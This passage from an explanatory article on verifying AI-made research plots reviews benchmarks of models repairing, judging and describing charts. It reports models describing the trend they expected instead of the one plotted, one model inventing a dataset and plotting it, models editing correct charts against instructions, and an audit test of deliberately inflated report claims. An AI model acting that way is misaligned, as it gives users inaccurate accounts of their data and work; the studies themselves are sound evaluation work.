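    results = json.load(f)

# ... draw the figure from results["rates"] ...

record = dict(results["source"])  # run names and log hashes
record["plot_commit"] = subprocess.check_output(
    ["git", "rev-parse", "HEAD"], text=True).strip()
fig.savefig("compliance.png",
            metadata={"Provenance": json.dumps(record)})
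```

The commit identifier names a saved version of the code in Git. It doesn't cover uncommitted edits, so the script should not save a final figure while there are any. *From Code to Figure* (2026) describes a similar system for physics simulations, in which the analysis code reads the identifiers from its dataset and can write them into the figure file together with its own version.

A screenshot loses this metadata, and so does an image pasted into slides in many cases. The team can print a shortened commit identifier in a corner of the plot, or keep the full record in a text file next to the image.

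The reviewers for *SCIRIGOR* also kept a trace of every file the plotting code opened. With such a trace, the script doesn't have to print the paths itself.

### Evidence that records help

Access to logs and code raised the overall accuracy of Luo and colleagues' AI judge from 51% to 74%. It helped most with data leakage, where test data gets into training, raising accuracy from 45.5% to 80%. That makes sense, because leakage is a fault in the code and often leaves no sign in the paper. However, the researchers planted some of the flaws by hand, and these may be easier to find than natural ones. Even with all the records, the judge wrongly flagged 30% of the projects that didn't have the flaw.

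How the records are organised also seems to matter. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves its state after every query and labels each version of the code with the query that produced it. They took 50 claims from the system's report, changed 25 to make the results look better, and asked an AI auditor to find the changed claims. The auditor reached an F1 score of 0.965 with the structured record. With only the report, it reached 0.268, which is lower than the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims.

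Auditors did worse on two other systems that also kept code and logs. In one case, a report had raised the data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The correct number was in the records, but the summary the auditors found only pointed to another file. The team could avoid this by storing each figure's values, run names and log locations together.

In a smaller test, Queen and colleagues gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. Four had the paper and code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the structured record and an AI auditor that could search it, and found an average of 3.5 each. The test can't separate the benefit of the record from that of the auditor, and with only four people in each group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. Still, it suggests that giving reviewers only the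 code alongside the paper may do little to help them find errors.

Outside readers often get no more than that. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 83% of research systems released code, but only 38% released seeds or execution traces. Even that 38% may overstate how many figures a reader could rebuild, because a system counted if it released either one, and a reader with only the seeds has to run the whole experiment again. The survey also recorded only what was public and did not test whether any of the code still ran.

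## How well AI models check plots

In published tests, models catch many faults in plots but miss many others, and they often change plots that were already right. Teams may still want a model to do the checking, because an agent can produce plots faster than a team can read values off them or rebuild them from logs.

### Repairing charts with planted flaws

The most direct test is VisAudit, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026. They made 1,900 flawed charts from 854 correct ones, using ten kinds of flaw: a wrong title, a wrong axis label, a missing legend, swapped legend labels, an altered value, two series with their data swapped, a missing series, the wrong chart type, a clipped axis, and a colour that contradicts the chart's description. Most of the charts had two or three flaws.

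Each agent received the chart's image and plotting code, a table of the correct data, and a written summary of what the chart should show. It could edit and run the code, look at the new image, and try again any number of times. In the easiest version of the test, the instructions named the flaw. In the main version, they said only that something was wrong. A third version added 300 correct charts, and the agent had to decide whether to change anything.

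A chart counted as fully repaired only if every property that the flaws had changed matched the original again.

| Model | Fully repaired, flaw named | Fully repaired, flaw not named | Correct charts left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.0% | 47.4% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.1% | 45.6% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.1% | 39.7% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 56.7% | 36.8% | 32.7% |
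| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1% | 30.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 60.2% | 27.7% | 72.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 35.1% | 25.1% | 33.0% |

Every model did better when the instructions named the flaw, so finding flaws is a large part of the difficulty. Repairing them is hard too. Even when told what was wrong, the best model failed on about a third of the charts. Gemini fully repaired 47.4% of the charts, and in some of the others it may have noticed a flaw but repaired it badly, or fixed two flaws out of three. Its rate of full repair was 60.5% for charts with one flaw and 39.7% for charts with three.

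A chart could count as fully repaired even if the model had introduced new errors, because a separate score covered the properties that should have stayed the same. Gemini did best on that score but still changed at least one such property in about a fifth of the charts.

Liu and colleagues tested no OpenAI models, and the Anthropic and Google models they tested were cheaper ones. Stronger models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, would probably score higher.

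### Swapped legends, clipped axes and altered values

The models' success depended heavily on the kind of flaw. The table gives the lowest and highest repair rates among the seven models on charts with a single flaw.

| Flaw | Flaw not named | Flaw named |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong title | 80.0–97.5% | 77.5–100% |
| Clipped axis | 32.5–85.0% | 40.0–95.0% |
| Swapped legend labels | 32.5–65.0% | 50.0–82.5% |
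| Altered value | 37.5–65.0% | 57.5–75.0% |
| Missing legend | 15.0–55.0% | 40.0–77.5% |
| Wrong chart type | 25.0–40.0% | 22.5–52.5% |

Each rate is based on only 40 charts per model, so a score of 60% could reflect a true rate from about 45% to 75%. Some results are also hard to explain. For example, Mistral Large 3 repaired 67.5% of the clipped axes unaided, but only 40.0% when the instructions mentioned the problem.

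The results for altered values are the most worrying, because these errors were large and easy to find. Liu and colleagues multiplied one number in the script by 0.45, 1.6 or 2.25, making it wrong by at least 55%. The typical table had 13 rows, and the agents could run Python, so they could have found the wrong number with a short program that compared the plotted values with the table. Yet no model repaired more than 65% of these charts unaided.

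The ten flaws don't include stale files, smoothing, unannounced log scales or bars that start above zero. The test also doesn't cover errors in the source table.

### Correct charts that models changed

In the version with correct charts, the models were instructed not to edit the script if the chart was faithful. They followed this instruction for 32.7% to 72.0% of the correct charts. Some of the unnecessary edits were harmless. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash edited 36% of the correct charts but changed a measured property in only 21%.

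Those rates would be a serious problem for a team whose plots are mostly right. Suppose 10 of its 100 plots contain one flaw each. At Gemini's rates, the agent would fully repair about six of the ten. It would also edit about 32 of the 90 correct plots, and in about 19 of those 32 it would change a title, value or other property that was right. It's therefore safer to have the agent list suspected faults and edit the script only after someone has confirmed them.

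### Repair without the source table

Liu and colleagues also repeated the main version with one input missing, using two of the models.

| Missing input | Gemma 4 31B, fully repaired | Qwen3-VL-235B, fully repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 27.7% |
| Source table | 38.8% | 24.5% |
| Written summary | 13.1% | 9.4% |
| Plotting code | 9.4% | 10.2% |

Removing the table made little difference, but the scripts in this benchmark contain their data as typed-in lists, so the agents still had nearly all the numbers. The result therefore doesn't show that a checker can work without the data. The script for a research plot usually reads its values from a file, and a checker that sees only that script and the image has no numbers to compare with the plot.

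The summary mattered so much partly because Liu and colleagues used a wrong title, chart type or colour as a flaw only if the summary stated the right one. Without the summary, an agent may be unable to recover the original title, and that one failure is enough to spoil the repair of a chart with three flaws.

For an altered value, the script contains the wrong number and the table contains the right one, so removing the table should do much more harm. The results for missing inputs combine all ten flaws, so averaging could easily hide a large drop for altered values.

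The experiment does support giving a checker a description of the intended figure, like the one needed to write a second script. In the team's case, a script that reads run 9 is consistent with run 9's results file, so a checker can't tell that the plot should have used run 10 unless it is told what the team wanted.

### Describing the trend a model expected

Agents often look at their own plots and describe them to the user, which should give them a chance to notice faults. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) tested whether they do, using a benchmark called bluffbench. They secretly altered 11 well-known datasets and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to plot the data and describe the result. In one dataset they reversed the horsepower column, so the plot showed more powerful cars travelling further on a gallon of fuel. All three models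 described the opposite trend, which is the one that holds for real cars.

The models did better on 13 invented datasets whose column names merely suggested a trend, but they still described only about half of the plots correctly. In one of these datasets, weekly study hours and exam scores were essentially unrelated, except that students who studied 20 to 25 hours had unusually high scores.

The models failed on the altered datasets because they reported what they already believed about the data, not because they couldn't read the plots. *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026) tested models on datasets with neutral column names such as `x` and `y`. Claude Opus 4.5 described 92% of the plots correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85% and GPT-5.2 100%. When the models saw only the image and hadn't written the plotting code, the scores were 100%, 87% and 97%.

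Altman and Couch then tried several remedies. In one, the model first wrote a note describing only the plot's visual features. This raised accuracy on the invented datasets to 92% but did not help with the well-known ones. In another, a second copy of the model described the plot without seeing the conversation or using the axis labels. Its descriptions were fairly accurate, but the first copy usually treated them as unreliable or ignored them. For example, in an altered dataset where larger diamonds cost less, the second copy described the pattern correctly, but the first copy's answer to the user still gave larger diamonds the higher price.

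Altman and Couch also warn that Gemini 3 Pro's scores don't reflect its real ability, because it often made up a dataset and plotted that instead of the data it had received.

Newer models largely overcame the original problem. Couch and Altman (2026), in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, report how the best score on the altered well-known datasets rose from one record-setting model to the next:

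| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

As in the first test, there were 11 datasets and three attempts at each, so 73% is 24 answers out of 33. Most of Claude Fable 5's failures occurred when a safety filter for biology passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Couch and Altman expect a human data scientist to score close to 100%, though they report no test of this.

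The test is also simpler than real work. The model has one tool and starts by drawing and interpreting the plot, whereas a real agent may do this hundreds of messages into a session. The test may also have been in newer models' training data.

### Subtle anomalies in long sessions

In July 2026, Posit, the software company where Couch and Altman work, described a harder test called bluffbench2. Its designers first tried the original trick in longer and messier sessions, but it no longer fooled the newest models. This result makes it less likely that memorisation explains the higher bluffbench scores.

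They therefore switched to small anomalies like those found in real data, such as a stuck sensor, a faulty join or mixed units. In one example, someone has filled in the missing cholesterol values from one study site using a fitted line, so a few points in the scatterplot lie exactly on a straight line. The agent makes unrelated plots and tables before the user asks for the plot with the anomaly. It gets a full point for mentioning the anomaly unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only after a question such as "what do you see in the plot?"

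The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. Half points were possible, so they may have mentioned up to 32% of the anomalies at some stage, but they missed most of them even when asked directly about the plot.

When the designers made the anomalies a little more obvious, models tended to report them consistently. Posit concludes that the models don't mention the faint versions because they can't detect them. In the January tests, by contrast, the models could read the trend but reported a different one.

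The models sometimes added an unrequested fitted line, and they were then much more likely to miss the anomaly. The lines may not have caused the misses, since the models may have added them more often to plots that were harder anyway. But a fitted line makes individual points harder to see, so there is little reason to allow one in a plot meant for checking.

The 16% may soon be out of date, because the best score on the first test rose from 39% to 73% in about three months. The spike in the penalty run is also obvious, and a current model would probably mention it. But if a faulty average moves one point by 0.01, the plot may show nothing unusual for any model to notice.

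### Accepting or rejecting a finished chart

A model can also judge only whether a chart is good enough. In the paired-chart test by Wu and colleagues, where models often missed faulty axes, the 26 models chose the better chart in 35.3% of pairs on average. A model had to choose correctly with the charts in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0%, GPT-5.2 79.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 53.6%. Some weaker models chose mostly by position. DeepSeek-VL, for example, picked the first chart 99.9% of the time.

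A team checking a new plot has no correct version to compare it with. Wu and colleagues' second test is somewhat closer to that situation. The model saw an original chart and either a copy or an edited version of it, and had to accept or reject the new one. About half of the 650 new charts were faulty.

| Model | Faulty edits rejected | Faulty copies rejected | Correct edits accepted | Correct copies accepted |
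|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.0% | 57.9% | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 83.7% | 90.7% | 64.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.7% | 56.1% | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Average of 26 models | 41.8% | 50.3% | 81.7% | 74.7% |

Most of the models were too lenient. Gemini 3 Pro was almost always right when it compared two charts side by side, but it accepted 36% of the faulty edits. In one example, the judge confirmed that a chart contained the requested change but missed several unrequested ones. Such a judge would approve the plot in which an agent moved the legend and swapped its labels.

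Wu and colleagues also took a majority vote over up to nine answers from the same model. Voting helped GPT-5.2 somewhat with edits and Gemini 3 Pro with copies, but made little difference for most open-weight models. Repeated answers from one model tend to miss the same things, as second scripts by the same model do.

Lenient judges can also make future plots worse, because developers use these judges to train models that write chart code. If a judge accepts a chart that looks plausible but is wrong, training rewards the model for drawing it.

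In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that models had the opposite problem and reported too many faults. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on 2,855 misleading charts and on 285 charts whose misleading element they had removed. In the prompt, they defined every possible fault and asked the model to list those that applied or say that none did.

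All three models did poorly, although they had beaten the general public on most questions in a chart-reading test. On the misleading charts, Claude named an average of 0.8 faults that didn't match the known one, compared with 1.5 for GPT and 1.8 for Gemini. On the corrected charts, the averages were 0.9, 1.5 and 2.2, so removing the real fault did not reduce the number of false ones.

Some of these complaints may have been reasonable. The most common one across the three models was that the chart was too small, which is partly a matter of taste. Claude most often complained that the chart cherry-picked data by leaving out inconvenient points. The image alone usually isn't enough to establish that.

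### Using a chart to check a number

A chart can also reveal that a correctly calculated number gives the wrong impression. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?*, built this check into EDAgent, a system that writes data-analysis reports. It works in four steps:

1. The system calculates a statistic by running code.
2. It names something that could make the statistic misleading, such as an extreme value or a small subgroup.
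3. It draws a chart that would show the problem.
4. It compares the chart with the planned interpretation, which it then keeps, qualifies or reconsiders.

In one dataset, the correlation between cars' horsepower and sales was −0.34, which suggests that more powerful cars sell less well. The chart showed one outlier, the Dodge Viper, with about 450 horsepower and low sales, and no clear trend among the other cars. EDAgent kept the correlation but warned that it might depend heavily on the Viper.

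The same check would help with the averages over the team's five evaluations, which make the penalty run look worse than the baseline. A chart of the two runs shows that the spike at step 800 could be the cause. Without that step, the averages are 0.235 for the penalty run and 0.268 for the baseline, so the penalty run looks better.

EDAgent's visual findings don't trigger new calculations, so it suggested recalculating the correlation without the Viper but didn't do it. The check also assumes that the chart is right. If the plotting code had dropped the Viper, the chart would have seemed to confirm that no single car mattered.

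Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 score the system's reports on 87 datasets. GPT-5.1 gave top marks to 93.1% of the reports for using charts to test the statistics, and to 87.4% for factual accuracy and consistency with the charts. Only 52.9% got top marks for warning about problems in the data.

These scores are weak evidence that the check works. GPT-5.1 also draws the charts and performs the visual check inside EDAgent, so it was partly scoring its own work. It scored each report once and received only sampled information about the data. Fu and colleagues acknowledge these limits but didn't compare the reports with any written without the visual check.

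### Asking a model for a useful check

An agent that has worked on the safety penalty all day has probably read that the team hopes the penalty will help. A new session has fewer expectations, especially if the team gives it a copy of the plot with the runs renamed A and B. The team should read the new session's description directly rather than send it back through the first agent, which may overrule it, as the models in Altman and Couch's test did. The new session can't check the run names if they are hidden, so the legend needs a separate check.

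A checker can describe a plot's lines from the image alone, but it also needs the code to find out where they came from. A smooth line could be raw data, a moving average or an invented curve. The AI judge in Luo and colleagues' study became much more accurate when it had the logs and code as well as the paper. The low repair scores without code in VisAudit are weaker evidence, because the agents had to redraw the whole chart and could have failed even after finding the flaw.

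Specific questions can help a lot. When the instructions in VisAudit pointed out that the legend was missing, Qwen3-VL's repair rate on those charts rose from 15% to 75%. A real user doesn't know which flaw to name, though, and a long list of possible faults can produce the kind of false alarms that Seto and colleagues found. It works better to ask for facts that someone can look up:

- What is the value of the line labelled "Baseline" at step 800?
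- Which file and column does that line come from?
- Do any values lie outside the axis limits?

To check the plotted values, the agent should compare them with the data in code and show the output. The agents in VisAudit could have done this, but many altered values remained wrong, so giving an agent the tools and asking whether the plot is correct isn't enough. The team can reuse the comparison script for every later plot, and its result won't depend on how well a model reads images.

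A model that looks at the image is then most useful for faults that the comparison can't detect, such as a legend box that covers the spike. When Wu and colleagues put badly positioned elements like this in one of two charts, Gemini 3 Pro chose the better chart in 90.9% of pairs and GPT-5.2 in 82.5%.
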